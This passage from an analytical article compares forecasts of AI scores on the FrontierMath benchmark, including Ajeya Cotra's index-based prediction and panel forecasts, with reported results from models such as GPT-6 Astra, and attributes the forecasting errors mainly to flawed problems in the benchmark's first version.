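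A broader market about events in 2026 avoids the problem by defining its FrontierMath options by the top score on Epoch's leaderboard (Manifold, 2025). In December 2025, the top score was 40.7% for Tiers 1–3 and 18.8% for Tier 4. Like Polymarket's June contracts, the market still uses the leaderboard if Epoch changes it.

### A forecast from an index of general ability

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had shared her answers to AI Digest's first survey, based her FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks into one number for each model. She predicted the index and then worked out the corresponding FrontierMath score, rather than extrapolating from earlier FrontierMath scores.

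The index assumes that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where C is the model's index value, D is the value at which a model scores 50% on that benchmark, and k is how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates all of these together from the published results. Once it has done so, a forecast of C implies a score on every benchmark in the index, including ones that few models have taken.

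The top value at the time was 154, held by Gemini 3 Pro, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra predicted 169 for the end of 2026, which corresponded to about 85% on Tiers 1–3. She lowered the percentage to "maybe 80%" because she thought progress would probably slow as the benchmark approached saturation. This adjustment seems to count the slowdown twice, since an S-shaped curve already flattens near the top.

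Her forecast of the index was close. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) reported a value of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September, ten months after Gemini 3 Pro came out. Her growth rate would have given 167. The FrontierMath score was 14 points above the 80% she forecast, so the error must come mostly from how she predicted the score from the index.

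A rough reconstruction of the curve passes through Gemini 3 Pro's actual 38% at an index of 154 and Cotra's forecast of 85% at 169. This gives a k of about 0.15 and a D of about 157, so a model at 166, such as GPT-6 Astra, should score 78%. Astra scored 93.7% on version 2 and would have scored about 56% on version 1, so the curve was too low for version 2 and too high for version 1. It was too high for version 1 because it assumed that a strong enough model could approach 100%, when the real limit was below 60%.

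If the curve keeps the same steepness but starts from Gemini 3 Pro's estimated 63% on version 2, it gives 91% at an index of 166, within three points of the actual score. GPT-6 Astra's particular strength in mathematics could explain the remaining gap, since Barry and Lee put it at 170 on a version of the index that uses only mathematics benchmarks. Epoch's real curve uses many models and may not pass through Gemini's score, but the calculation suggests that flawed problems, rather than faster progress, caused nearly all of Cotra's error.

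The same split gives quite different results for the panel's forecasts. In the table below, a plus sign means GPT-6 Astra scored above the forecast. The version 1 column uses the 56% estimate, and the correction adds 38 points in every row.

| Forecast for Tiers 1–3 | Predicted | Difference on version 1 | Difference on version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, end of 2027 | 38% | +18 | +56 |
| Experts, end of 2027 | 55% | +1 | +39 |
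| Public, end of 2030 | 50% | +6 | +44 |
| Experts, end of 2030 | 75% | −19 | +19 |
| Cotra, end of 2026 | 80% | −24 | +14 |

The version 1 column understates progress, because scores on that version could hardly rise any further. It also compares a score from 2026 with forecasts for later years. The experts' 55% for the end of 2027 is equivalent to about 92% on version 2, so models reached the experts' predicted level at least 14 months early. The correction accounts for almost all of the experts' 2027 error in percentage points, but none of their error in timing.

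Both causes matter for the public's forecast. The forecast of 38% for 2027 is equivalent to 63% on version 2, and GPT-5.2 had already passed that level in December 2025, two years early.

### AI Digest's question for the end of 2026

AI Digest's second survey covered Tier 4 instead of the base set. The AI Futures Project, which helped write it, gave 25 January 2026 as the closing date. The best Tier 4 score was 19% at the start of that month, and Epoch announced GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 31% later that month. As in the first survey, respondents therefore had different starting points depending on when they answered.

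GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on version 2 of Tier 4, so if Eli Lifland, the judge, accepts that version, every forecast below 100% is too low. In version 1, only 29 to 31 of the 48 private problems were sound, and a model that solved exactly those would have scored between 60% and 65%. A respondent who predicted 60% in January could be almost exactly right or 40 points too low, depending on the version used. Lifland's rules let him use an updated version of "comparable difficulty". The case for doing so is a little weaker for Tier 4 than for the base set, because Epoch removed seven of the 48 private problems, all of which respondents had expected to count.
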